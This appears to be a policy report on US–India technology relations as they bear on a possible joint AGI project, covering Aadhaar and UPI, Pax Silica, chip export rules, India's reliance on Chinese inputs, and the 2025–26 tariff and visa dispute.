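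The system has had serious data leaks. In January 2018 a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees for a login that revealed the names and addresses attached to Aadhaar numbers. UIDAI said no one had breached its biometric database, which may well be true, but it also filed a police complaint naming the reporter. In 2022 India's national auditor found that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers and handled complaints poorly.

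In September 2018, the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that the government could require an Aadhaar number for welfare benefits and income tax, but not for bank accounts or mobile phones. It also struck down the provision that had let private companies demand Aadhaar by contract, and limited the storage of authentication records to six months. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole law because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of parliament cannot block.

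The government has since loosened several of the court's limits on Aadhaar. Parliament restored voluntary use by banks and phone companies in 2019, and new rules in 2025 opened Aadhaar checks to many more private organisations. More than 600 organisations now use Aadhaar, according to Prokerala's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

### How far has it spread?

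India made digital public infrastructure (DPI) a theme of its G20 presidency, and in 2023 the group's digital ministers agreed a voluntary framework for it. The framework describes DPI as shared systems that are secure, can work together and may use open standards. India has also signed cooperation agreements on the India Stack with more than 20 countries, but many of these commit the two sides only to sharing experience.

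Identity software has progressed further than the agreements. A research institute in Bengaluru began developing MOSIP, a free, open-source identity platform, in 2018, with money from the Gates Foundation and other donors. The Philippines and Ethiopia have each used it to register tens of millions of people, and many other countries are still running pilots. MOSIP is an encouraging precedent for AI because each government runs the software on its own machines, so India cannot switch it off.

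UPI's presence abroad is limited. In France, the United Arab Emirates and several other countries, it mostly lets Indian travellers pay certain shops from their Indian accounts. A link with Singapore, which opened in February 2023, lets people in the two countries send each other money directly. In 2024 NPCI's international arm signed agreements to help Namibia and Peru build their own payment systems. Those agreements would spread Indian technology much further than tourist payments do, if people use the systems.

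Other countries can copy the idea without India. Brazil's central bank launched an instant-payment system, Pix, in 2020. Business Today's *UPI processed 23.2 billion transactions in May* (2026) cites a BCG report that lists India, Brazil and Colombia as examples of the shift to national payment systems.

### The card networks' complaint

Visa and Mastercard have complained to the US government that India favours its own payment systems. In 2018 Mastercard objected that Modi was using nationalism to promote RuPay, NPCI's card network. The US trade representative's annual reports on trade barriers include the complaint about favouritism, along with objections to India's rules on storing payment data.

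The companies' complaint has some merit, because NPCI runs RuPay and UPI, which compete with their cards, and also writes UPI's rules. When NPCI first let people link credit cards to UPI in 2022, it allowed only RuPay cards. The ban on merchant fees covered RuPay debit cards and UPI but not the foreign card networks, so merchants had good reason to prefer the Indian systems.

But American interests are divided, since Google and Walmart have gained hundreds of millions of users from the same policy. Washington may still become less tolerant. In July 2025 it opened a trade investigation into Brazil that included its government's support for electronic payment services, widely understood to mean Pix, the country's public payment system. If the United States treats a public payment system as an unfair barrier, it could make the same complaint about a subsidised public AI service.

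### What carries over to AI

India already applies parts of this approach to AI. Besides the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised chips, it has AIKosh, a platform for sharing datasets, and Bhashini, a government programme that offers translation and speech tools for Indian languages. Datasets and language tools fit this approach well because thousands of developers can use the same copy. Chips fit less well because two laboratories cannot use the same hour of chip time, so officials must decide who gets it.

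People+ai, a group housed at a foundation that Nilekani co-founded, has proposed a network of small data centres that share technical standards. A developer could rent computing power from any of them, much as a UPI user can pay someone who uses a different bank. The network might be useful for running small models, but its scattered sites would not help much with training frontier models.

UIDAI is also preparing for AI agents that prove people's identity for them, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*. An agent might one day apply for a benefit, using Aadhaar to prove the applicant's identity, an account aggregator to prove their income and UPI to pay a fee. This would make the India Stack more valuable, but India would still need a capable model to run the agent.

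India cannot make that model public in the way it made payments public. One reason is that UPI costs $2.1 billion a year to run, while Belfield expects frontier training to need hundreds of billions within a few years. Another is secrecy. A payment standard becomes more useful as more people copy it, but copying the weights of a frontier model would defeat the purpose of a closed project. India also had legal power over every bank that joined UPI, whereas its only power over a laboratory in California is to restrict the laboratory's business in India.

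The two approaches therefore compete over access more than over development. India could ask an allied project to serve its models through a common Indian gateway, which any licensed company could use at the same price. The weights could stay in the United States, so the gateway would add little risk of theft. It would prevent one American company from choosing which Indian businesses could use the models, but Washington could still cut off the whole gateway.

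Aadhaar could also help with safety. If the project wanted to limit dangerous abilities to known users, an electronic identity check would be a cheap first step, although it would not show what a user intended. It would also create another reason to record what people do, in a country where the courts and parliament have argued for years about how far such records should go.

Distributing the project's income to Indians would be the easiest task, because the government already pays welfare into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and India held the 0.9 per cent share it might receive under Forethought's plan, India would get $9 billion a year, or about $6 per person. The India Stack could deliver that money cheaply, but India would have to negotiate to get more.

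## What have the US–India technology initiatives since 2023 delivered?

US–India technology cooperation since January 2023 has produced results including a radar satellite, an Indian astronaut's stay on the International Space Station, a chip-packaging plant and some looser American export rules, but few of the results are in AI. The two governments have not trained a model together or built a shared compute cluster, and no agreement they have signed requires them to. So far they have built an arrangement for securing supply chains and selling American technology, with a few elements that a joint AI project could use.

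### From iCET to the San Francisco Declaration

President Biden and Prime Minister Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022. Their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, held its first meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023) lists the two governments' commitments, which included joint research on AI and quantum computing, cooperation on chips and space, and a "bridge" between their defence start-ups. The US also promised to quickly review an application by General Electric (GE) to build fighter-jet engines in India, and to work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting supercomputer technology.

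No treaty backed these initiatives. iCET's strength was the seniority of the people running it, since the two national security councils could press slower ministries to act. Chaudhuri (2023) cautioned in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?* that iCET was a set of separate streams of work, not designed to produce a single deal.

Sullivan and Doval held the last iCET review in June 2024. Trump and Modi's joint statement of February 2025 left out iCET and introduced a very similar initiative called TRUST, as The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* noted. The statement, published on the Indian prime minister's website (PMIndia, 2025), names nobody to run TRUST. The statement's main AI promise was a roadmap, due by the end of 2025, for financing, building and powering "large-scale U.S.-origin AI infrastructure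 in India". That is a plan for American companies to sell to India or build there, rather than for the two countries to develop AI together.

India signed two more documents in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. One was the declaration of Pax Silica, which Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads. Its members "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, according to the text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The other was a joint US–India statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reprints it, and nearly every commitment uses a verb such as "plan", "seek" or "intend". The firmest commitment is to adopt regulation that favours innovation and investment, which would require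 little sacrifice from India.

These documents also moved the work to different officials. The national security advisers had run iCET, while Helberg's office and India's IT ministry handle Pax Silica. The new officials are well placed to arrange investment and purchases, but they have less authority over secrets and military technology, which an AGI project would have to share.

Pax Silica held a summit in Washington in June 2026, where 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI much like the one India had signed in February. India used the summit to raise its fear of losing access to advanced AI. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, as saying that the Americans gave an assurance that technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off". If Krishnan's account is right, this was the most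 valuable thing India obtained in Washington. But the assurance was oral, and it does not appear in any well-known American text.

The most recent document is the San Francisco Declaration, which India, the United States and eight other governments signed on 15 November 2026. American officials present it as protection for the supply chains of "Super Intelligence", but it is less close to an AGI project than that phrase suggests. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and communications systems, and sensitive technology, including software and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile actor a military advantage. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

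Frontier model weights would easily fit the first category, so India has accepted in principle that partners should protect such things together, but it has not accepted any particular safeguard. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation without the legal obligations of a treaty, and any concrete measures will depend on later decisions. India's place among the first ten signatories is also less exclusive than it looks, because Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026).

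### Promises and results

The two governments have done best in space and worst in AI.

| Promise | When made | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build GE's F414 jet engine in India | January 2023 (review of GE's application) | Memorandum in June 2023; companies still negotiating a contract at the end of 2025 | Delayed |
| Connect defence start-ups (INDUS-X) | January 2023 | Launched in June 2023; three summits by September 2024 | Delivered, on a small scale |
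| Micron chip-packaging plant in Gujarat | June 2023 | Opened in February 2026, over a year late | Delivered late |
| Plant making chips for both countries' armed forces | September 2024 | No well-known report of production | Delayed |
| NISAR radar satellite | 2014, before iCET | Launched on 30 July 2025 | Delivered late |
| Joint research including AI | January 2023 | 23 grants worth about $15 million by September 2024 | Delivered, on a small scale |
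| Roadmap for AI infrastructure | February 2025 | No well-known published version; due by the end of 2025 | Delayed |
| Cooperation on AI compute | February 2025 | Private data-centre deals, but no shared government cluster | Delayed |

The jet-engine deal matters most as a test of trust, because very few countries can make a modern fighter engine and those that can guard the technology closely. GE and Hindustan Aeronautics, India's state-owned aircraft maker, signed their memorandum while Modi was in Washington, and the US government cleared the proposal within months. GE reportedly agreed to transfer about 80 per cent of the engine's technology by value. Negotiations over price and the details of the transfer have caused most of the delay since then. Hindustan Aeronautics has kept buying finished engines of an older GE type, including 113 ordered in November 2025, even though GE had delivered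 the first engine from an earlier order more than a year late.

INDUS-X has run contests in which American and Indian start-ups work on the same military problems, such as tracking ships and communicating underwater. Trump and Modi thought well enough of it to announce a sister programme, INDUS Innovation, for space, energy and other civilian technology. INDUS-X has introduced companies to each other, but no large military order is known to have resulted.

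American companies have not brought fabrication, the most valuable part of chip-making, to India. Micron's plant in Gujarat assembles and tests memory chips made elsewhere, and Indian governments agreed to pay 70 per cent of its $2.75 billion cost. India's first large fabrication plant, also in Gujarat, is a project of Tata and a Taiwanese company, PSMC. An opinion article in ThePrint warns that without sustained investment India could remain confined to packaging and assembly. Packaging is still useful, because AI chips need a lot of memory and advanced packaging has been in short supply, but it would not give India the kind of leverage over the supply chain that the Netherlands or Taiwan has.

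The NISAR satellite, which maps small movements of the Earth's surface, is the best evidence that the two countries can build something difficult together. The American and Indian space agencies each supplied one of its two radars. An Indian rocket put it into orbit using an Indian cryogenic stage, a technology that the United States had tried to stop India from acquiring in 1992. A month earlier, Shubhanshu Shukla had become the first Indian to visit the International Space Station, after training promised under iCET. The United States also eased its missile-technology export policy in January 2025 and removed three Indian nuclear organisations from a list of restricted buyers.

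The initiatives have delivered little in AI. The 23 research grants also covered chips, telecommunications and vehicles, so only part of the $15 million went to AI. In February 2025 the two governments pledged to cooperate on "development and access to compute and processors for AI". They used almost the same words a year later in the AI Opportunity Partnership, and the statement signed by 35 countries in June 2026 included a similar line. Companies are building data centres in India, but the cheap land and the tax holiday would probably have drawn them without the initiatives.

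After TRUST began, the Carnegie Endowment reported a suggestion that the US and Indian governments jointly support open-weight models and exempt them from export controls, to reassure the many Indian developers who build on them. The AI Opportunity Partnership does not mention open-weight models.

### How American chip rules ranked India

In January 2023 Washington promised to lower barriers to supercomputer exports to India. On 6 January 2025, while Sullivan was in New Delhi, the two governments listed their achievements in the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025). A week later the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which proposed a new barrier to such exports and left India out of a favoured group of 18 countries.

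The 18 were Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven Western European states. They include all eight countries that Forethought would make founders alongside the United States. The rule put India in the middle group, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes India's access to advanced chips under it as "license-only". A typical country in that group could import about 50,000 advanced chips over three years before needing special approval. That was more than the roughly 38,000 in India's public pool, but a one-gigawatt data centre could hold over ten times that limit.

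Under the rule, American cloud companies could have got approval to place up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI compute in any one middle-group country, without it counting towards that country's limit. Google could therefore have built a very large site in India while the limit constrained an Indian competitor. The rule would have pushed India towards hosting American compute rather than owning its own.

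India's placement in the diffusion rule's middle group stung partly because India has had STA-1 status since 2018. This status lets exporters send it many sensitive goods without individual licences, as they can to close allies. But the middle group also included Israel, Singapore and Poland, which is a NATO member.

The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Exporters can now generally ship advanced chips to Indian companies without a licence. The same regulation sets new licence requirements for five countries, not including India. Shipments to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if exporters meet reporting rules, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026).

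India's absence from that list is good news for New Delhi, but American officials were judging the risk of smuggling, not the value of a partnership. Membership of Pax Silica offers little protection against being listed, as Singapore's case shows. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and reports that it was on the list appeared the next day.

### Why India joined Pax Silica late

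Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India was the only Quad member not among them, and the US government did not fully explain why in public. Vision IAS's *The chip Pax Silica can’t ignore* (2026) summarises two suspicions in the Indian press, that India's technology was not advanced enough and that it depended too heavily on Chinese imports.

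India's chip industry and its imports from China barely changed in the ten weeks before it joined Pax Silica in February, so neither can explain why it was admitted then. Its relations with Washington, however, had improved. The two countries had been in dispute over tariffs and Russian oil for much of 2025. In January the new American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would receive an invitation, and in early February the governments agreed the framework of an interim trade deal, set out in the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026). India signed the Pax Silica declaration two weeks later. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treated this as another sign that the two sides were resetting relations.

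A second reason may be that Washington had broadened its view of who could join. Pax Silica at first seemed to be a group of chip-making countries, but Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and energy but no advanced chip industry, joined in January. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), with Kazakhstan, El Salvador and Panama among the newer ones. Membership is now weaker evidence of American trust because it has become easier to get.

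In June 2026, Helberg said in answer to a journalist's question that India "has the potential" to be a "comprehensive partner". His examples were making chips, processing critical minerals and encouraging software developers, according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). He seems to have meant that India could contribute at many points in the supply chain, while some members matter for only one. He did not mention training models together, and he was not announcing a formal rank.

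### The Chinese parts in Indian products

India has joined a coalition that aims to reduce dependence on China, but its factories rely on China for much of what they use. India buys 80 to 90 per cent of its rare earth magnets and related materials from Chinese suppliers, according to Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026). These magnets are used in electric motors and many other products. India has the world's third-largest reserves of rare earths but little capacity to refine them, while China does about 90 per cent of the world's processing.

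In April 2025, China used this position to restrict exports of seven rare earth elements in response to American tariffs. India was not the target, but in May Chinese magnet exports to India fell to their lowest level in five years, and Indian makers of electric vehicles faced delays. When China resumed sales, it required Indian buyers to certify that they would not re-export the materials to the United States, and the Indian companies complied.

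That condition could leave an Indian company facing conflicting demands if it buys Chinese magnets and sells components to an American data-centre builder. China can make its supply conditional on keeping the magnets out of America, while Pax Silica partners may ask the company to stop using Chinese suppliers. The company can satisfy both only if it has another source of magnets, and at present it probably has none at a competitive price. A truce between Washington and Beijing in October 2025 eased the problem, but India has no control over whether it lasts.

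India depends on China for much more than magnets. Bhowmick (2026) told a US congressional commission that Chinese inputs are used throughout India's production of electronics, machinery, renewable energy equipment, chemicals and medicines. China supplied 15 per cent of India's imported goods in the 2024 financial year, according to USIP's *How Vulnerable Is India to Chinese Economic Coercion?*. That share is large given that crude oil and liquefied gas, which India does not buy from China, make up a quarter of its import bill. An essay in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #228* argues that India cannot meet its electronics targets without more Chinese chips, investment and skilled workers.

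Indian supporters of Pax Silica see dependence on China as the reason to join. Helberg told his hosts in New Delhi that the two countries were saying "no to weaponised dependency", and India needs foreign partners to learn refining. But refineries take years to build, and in the meantime China can cut supplies in a week. Jeffrey Bean, a technology analyst quoted by Business Standard, adds that if every country builds its own processing at once, all of them will probably fail. A coalition could avoid this by dividing the work among its members, but Pax Silica has not published a plan to do so.

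*India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework* (Desai, 2026) calls India's position "selective technological alignment". India's imports from China, including magnets, help explain why it stays selective. If India joined an AGI project, Beijing could punish Indian industry in response, which is a greater danger than Chinese magnets compromising a model. India would then have to weigh access to a future technology against factory jobs it could lose within months.

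### Joint development or sales?

For the United States, Pax Silica fits closely with a campaign to export American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to promote foreign sales of the "American AI stack", which runs from chips and servers to models and finished applications. *India and the United States* (Mohan 2026), a brief from the Singapore research institute ISAS, presents India's entry as a renewal of the technology relationship after a turbulent year, and describes India's engineers, data and market as "indispensable" to Washington. That is too strong, since American companies already hire the engineers and serve the market, but these are the things that attract them. The two governments were more explicit about the commercial aim in the February trade framework, where they expected to increase trade in technology products, including the graphics processors used in data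 centres.

Public money for the coalition is small and uncertain. In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million, which all the members' projects would share, would be about a thousandth of the hundreds of billions that Belfield expects frontier training to cost.

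The *U.S.-India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026), a proposal to the two governments from the Washington think tank SCSP, would go much further than iCET or TRUST. It would combine American frontier research, chip design and compute with Indian engineers, data and demand. The fact that SCSP is proposing such a partnership suggests that the earlier initiatives had not created one.

India is therefore still a customer in AI. It can buy American chips and use American models, and Krishnan has reported an assurance that this will continue, but India has no guaranteed access and no share in building the models. The working group on security could become a first step towards closer cooperation if it produced common rules for vetting staff and guarding data centres, but the declaration only proposes the group.

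The NISAR satellite shows that deeper cooperation is possible, but also why it would be harder in AI. The two space agencies took eleven years to get from agreement to launch, and they could divide the work so that each built its own radar without sharing the design. A frontier model is harder to divide this way, because anyone who holds the complete weights has the whole product. An AI project could still divide some of the peripheral work, with Indian teams preparing language data, testing models or adapting them for local use. It would need a much faster timetable than NISAR's, since Belfield's partnership would train a new model every year or two.

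## What did the trade and visa dispute of 2025 show about the partnership?

Military exercises and American investment in India continued through the dispute, while trade talks, leaders' meetings and government technology work slowed or stopped. The Trump administration put duties of up to 50 per cent on Indian goods and a $100,000 fee on new work visas that go mostly to Indians. US courts later ruled against the legal basis of both, but the administration turned to other laws to pursue similar aims. In early December 2026 the two countries still had no signed trade deal. The most worrying part for an AGI project is that Washington used India's need for the American market to press it on a separate matter, its purchases of Russian oil.

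### From a ceasefire to a 50 per cent tariff

Relations first soured over a ceasefire. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, mostly Indian tourists, in Kashmir. On 10 May Trump announced a truce before either government did and credited American mediation. Indian officials said the two armies had agreed to it directly, at Pakistan's request. Trump also claimed that he had used trade to make both sides stop, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made a similar claim to a US court to defend the president's tariff powers. India denied that trade had come up.

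Any Indian prime minister would have found it hard to accept Trump's version, because India has insisted for decades that its disputes with Pakistan are for the two countries alone to settle. Modi told Trump so by phone in June. That same week, Trump hosted Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, for lunch at the White House. Many Indians suspect that the tariffs were revenge for denying Trump the credit. The timing fits, but trade talks had also stalled over India's protection of its farmers, and that alone would be enough to explain the tariffs.

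Trump set the first tariff at 25 per cent in an order of 31 July, and it took effect a week later. A second order on 6 August added another 25 per cent from 27 August because India was importing Russian oil. Trump had threatened this penalty in late July, after the trade negotiations reached an impasse, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Trump Administration Imposes Secondary Tariffs on India* (2025).

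The president imposed both tariffs without a vote in Congress, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports during a national emergency. For the first tariff, the declared emergency was America's trade deficit. For the second, which the White House set out in *Addressing Threats to the United States*, it was Russia's conduct towards Ukraine.

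American importers paid the duties, and Indian exporters lost orders. Makers of clothes, jewellery, carpets and leather goods suffered most, along with shrimp farmers. Roughly a third of India's exports to the United States were exempt, including medicines, smartphones and many other electronics, and tariffs on goods did not apply to software services. The tariffs therefore had little effect on the industries closest to AI.

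India's foreign ministry called the oil tariff "unfair, unjustified and unreasonable". The ministry had a point about fairness, since China bought more Russian oil than India and faced no equivalent penalty. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, while India had no comparable leverage and did not retaliate.

### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreigner for a skilled job, usually for three years at first. On 19 September 2025 Trump barred new H-1B workers from entering unless their employer paid $100,000. He used a president's power under immigration law to suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival would harm the country. In the proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), he accused IT outsourcing companies of using the visas to replace Americans with cheaper staff.

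The proclamation did not mention India, but Indians were bound to be the most affected. Workers born in India received 71 per cent of the roughly 399,000 H-1B approvals in the 2024 fiscal year, according to official data reported by IANS (2026). Hindustan Times' *H-1B holders may face tougher scrutiny under proposed US rule* (2026) gives their share the following year as about 70 per cent. These totals include extensions, to which the fee did not apply. In 2024, Indians received about 203,000 of the 258,000 approvals for continuing employment and about 57 per cent of the remaining 141,000 or so. Employers also owed no fee when they hired foreign graduates of American universities who were switching from a student visa, and many first-time H-1B holders come by that route.

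Spread over three years, the fee adds about $33,000 a year to the cost of each worker. That is a third of the salary of an engineer on $100,000, enough to stop many companies from hiring, but less than 2 per cent of the salary of a frontier researcher on $2 million. The homeland security secretary could also exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest. An AGI project could therefore have kept recruiting the few Indian researchers it wanted from abroad, if the government chose to help.

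In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, ruling for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). The court found that the policy breached the separation of powers and the law on how agencies make rules (Thyagarajan, *Here is why US Court struck down President Donald Trump’s $100,000 H-1B*, 2026). An appeals court declined to revive the fee in July.

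Trump nevertheless extended the order in September 2026 for another year, although the government could not collect the fee while the ruling stood. Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two appeals still before the courts. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). If the department completes that process, opponents will lose one of the arguments that defeated the original fee.

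Other changes may outlast the fee. A rule that took effect in February 2026 gives better-paid applicants more entries in the annual visa lottery, which helps senior researchers and hurts graduates. In October the department proposed ending the requirement that officers defer to an earlier approval when a worker seeks an extension. This would affect Indians more than the fee does, because they hold 79 per cent of the approvals for continuing employment. The department estimates that the change would lead to only about 6,000 extra requests for evidence a year among 208,000 affected petitions. Each request has added 64 days on average.

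Large IT outsourcing companies have already cut their H-1B registrations by 92 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). Some of the work is moving to India, and Reuters names Alphabet, Google's parent company, among the big users of the visa that are expanding there. This suits India's government in that it keeps engineers at home, but they would still work for American companies.

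### A deal that American law kept undoing

The two governments announced terms for resolving the dispute on 6 February 2026. Washington would lower its 25 per cent tariff to 18 per cent, and India would cut or end its duties on all American industrial goods and a range of farm products. Trump also issued an order removing the separate oil tariff from the following day. The order allowed refunds and required the US Commerce Department to monitor India's oil imports, and the tariff could be brought back, according to International Trade Insights (2026).

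The United States had still not put the 18 per cent rate into effect on 10 February (EY, 2026). Ten days later the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. The decision removed the legal basis for both the 25 per cent rate and the lower rate India had just negotiated.

The administration first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits a duty of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. It then used Section 301 of the same act, which lets the US trade representative investigate a foreign practice and impose duties in response. Section 301 is slower than an emergency order but harder to overturn, because Congress expressly authorised duties under it.

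One US investigation concerned countries that fail to ban imports made with forced labour. In June the US trade representative proposed an additional 12.5 per cent tariff on India and 53 other countries (The Week, *More Trump tariffs?*, 2026). India denied the charge. Nine economies that had promised Washington such bans, including Bangladesh, Indonesia and Malaysia, faced a proposed 10 per cent tariff (Mondaq, *US Proposes New 12.5% Tariffs on India*). India eventually got the 10 per cent rate as well.

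A second investigation, into "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, led to a larger tariff threat. In November the trade representative proposed duties on 14 economies, with up to 25 per cent for India, the highest rate after Vietnam's 35 per cent. India's rate would fall to 17 per cent if it signed a trade agreement. *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks* (Dey, 2026) lists the accusations against India, which include its subsidies for factories that increase their sales, its weak enforcement of labour law, and its capacity to make 154 gigawatts of solar modules when domestic demand is 53. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

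| Period | Extra US duty on many Indian goods | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 26 August 2025 | 25% | IEEPA |
| 27 August 2025 to 6 February 2026 | 50% | IEEPA |
| 7 February 2026 until the court ruling | 25%, with a cut to 18% agreed | IEEPA |
| After the ruling | Temporary duty, legal maximum 15% | Section 122 |
| November 2026 | 10% | Section 301, forced labour |
| Proposed for 2027 | Up to 25%, or 17% with a trade deal | Section 301, excess capacity |

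Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, called the proposed cut in the US tariff from 25 to 17 per cent a significant achievement, according to Hindustan Times' *'Excellent trade deal with US'* (2026). But Indian exporters were then paying an extra 10 per cent, so 17 per cent would be an increase. The Indian government cares more about how its rate compares with those of rivals such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, since American shops choose between suppliers. A rate of 17 per cent could still be a good result by that measure.

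The investigation is also hard to reconcile with Pax Silica. Washington wants India to build factories that reduce the coalition's dependence on China, but is now threatening to penalise the subsidies India uses to attract them. One of its complaints is that Indian exporters rely on Chinese parts, a problem the subsidies are supposed to help solve.

The trade deal was still unsigned on 3 December 2026, a day after American negotiators left New Delhi following three days of talks. Piyush Goyal, India's commerce minister, complained that day that the two sides had already finalised it "on more than one occasion" before American rules changed. He said India had kept "the same leader, the same laws", and predicted that the two countries would finish soon (Times of Oman, *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress*, 2026). He had made similar predictions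 before, including on 15 October, when he described the first part of the deal as finalised.

### What broke, what slowed and what continued

| Channel | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade talks | US negotiators called off a visit in August 2025, and talks resumed in September | Broke, then partly recovered |
| Visas | New fee, blocked in court; further restrictions under way | Worsened |
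| Leaders' meetings | Modi and Trump spoke by phone but did not meet between February 2025 and the end of that year | Slowed |
| Russian oil | India kept buying under the tariff and cut back after US sanctions on Russian companies | Partly changed |
| Military exercises | Army exercise in Alaska in September 2025, naval exercise off Guam in November | Continued |
| Defence framework | Ministers signed a ten-year agreement on 31 October 2025 | Continued |
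| Technology working groups | TRUST missed its deadline for an AI roadmap; Pax Silica began without India | Slowed |
| Private investment | Google and Microsoft announced large data-centre projects in late 2025 | Continued |

The military record is the best evidence that the partnership can survive a quarrel. Indian soldiers began their annual exercise with the US Army in Alaska on 1 September 2025, five days after the 50 per cent tariff took effect. Two months later the defence ministers, Pete Hegseth and Rajnath Singh, met in Kuala Lumpur and signed a framework for the next ten years of cooperation, following similar documents from 2005 and 2015. Trump and Modi had promised the framework in February, so the officials were completing an existing plan, but they did so despite the dispute. Arms purchases were more sensitive. Reuters reported in August that India had paused plans to buy American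 weapons, but the Indian defence ministry denied it.

Technology cooperation followed the political mood much more closely. India joined Pax Silica only after the February trade framework had eased the dispute. The NISAR radar satellite did go into orbit on 30 July 2025, the day Trump announced the first tariff, but the two space agencies had already built it, and cancelling the launch would have wasted years of work. Officials could, however, leave an AI roadmap unwritten without any visible loss. Joint AI projects would be most vulnerable to a dispute at the start, before either side had put much into them.

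Private investors appear to have ignored the dispute. Google announced its Visakhapatnam data centre in October 2025 and Microsoft its Indian investment plan in December, both while the 50 per cent tariff was in force. These announcements are weaker evidence of trust than they seem, because data centres provide services, which the tariffs did not cover.

Trade in goods has recovered. India's exports to the United States rose by 14.5 per cent from a year earlier in April to October 2026, to $59.5 billion, and its imports from the United States rose by 27.6 per cent. Part of the rise in exports is a return to normal, because the 50 per cent tariff was in force for more than two of the same months of 2025.

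### Did the pressure change India's oil purchases?

Russia supplied only a tiny part of India's crude oil before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but more than a third by mid-2025. Indian refiners bought it because Western sanctions had made it cheap. The US tariff on Indian goods was an odd way to stop them, because it hurt businesses such as garment factories in Tiruppur, which had no say over what the refiners bought. The refiners kept buying Russian oil through September and October.

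Indian refiners bought less Russian oil towards the end of the year, after the United States imposed sanctions in October on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. A refiner that dealt with either company risked losing access to American banks and customers. The timing suggests that the sanctions did more than the tariff to reduce these purchases, although the tariff gave the Indian government a reason to want them reduced.

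The two governments have never given the same account of what India promised. In the February order, Trump wrote that India had "committed to stop directly or indirectly importing" Russian oil, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Removes India's 25% Russia-Related Tariff After Deal* (2026). The joint statement issued the same day does not mention Russian oil. Indian officials avoided confirming the promise and repeated that India would buy oil according to price and its energy needs. Refiners were still importing some Russian oil when the order took effect.

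This ambiguity was useful because it let Trump announce a concession and Modi deny having made one. India did give up some cheap oil under pressure, as it had given up Iranian and Venezuelan oil in Trump's first term, but it refused to present this as compliance with US demands. Such ambiguity would be much harder to maintain in an AGI project, where partners would need to agree exactly who may see the weights and what happens if someone breaks the rules.

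The Supreme Court's ruling removed the legal basis for the oil tariff. Basis Point Insight's *US Reduces Tariff on India to 10%* warns that Washington could still penalise India over Russian oil in another way, having recently imposed country-specific tariffs on Brazil and Canada.

### Resilience or leverage?

The hopeful reading is that two decades of work had built institutions strong enough to sustain the partnership without the leaders' help. During the dispute, soldiers trained together, defence officials finished their agreement, and diplomats kept talking. Within six months of the second tariff, the two governments had a framework deal. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, by contrast, most American sanctions stayed in place for over three years.

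The more pessimistic reading is that Washington will use any Indian dependence as leverage. In a November 2026 list of kept promises, the White House itself credited "using tariffs as leverage" for trade agreements with India and others. IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) points out that India had not signed one. Dey reports that some Indian exporters and economists also see the latest tariff proposal as a pressure tactic.

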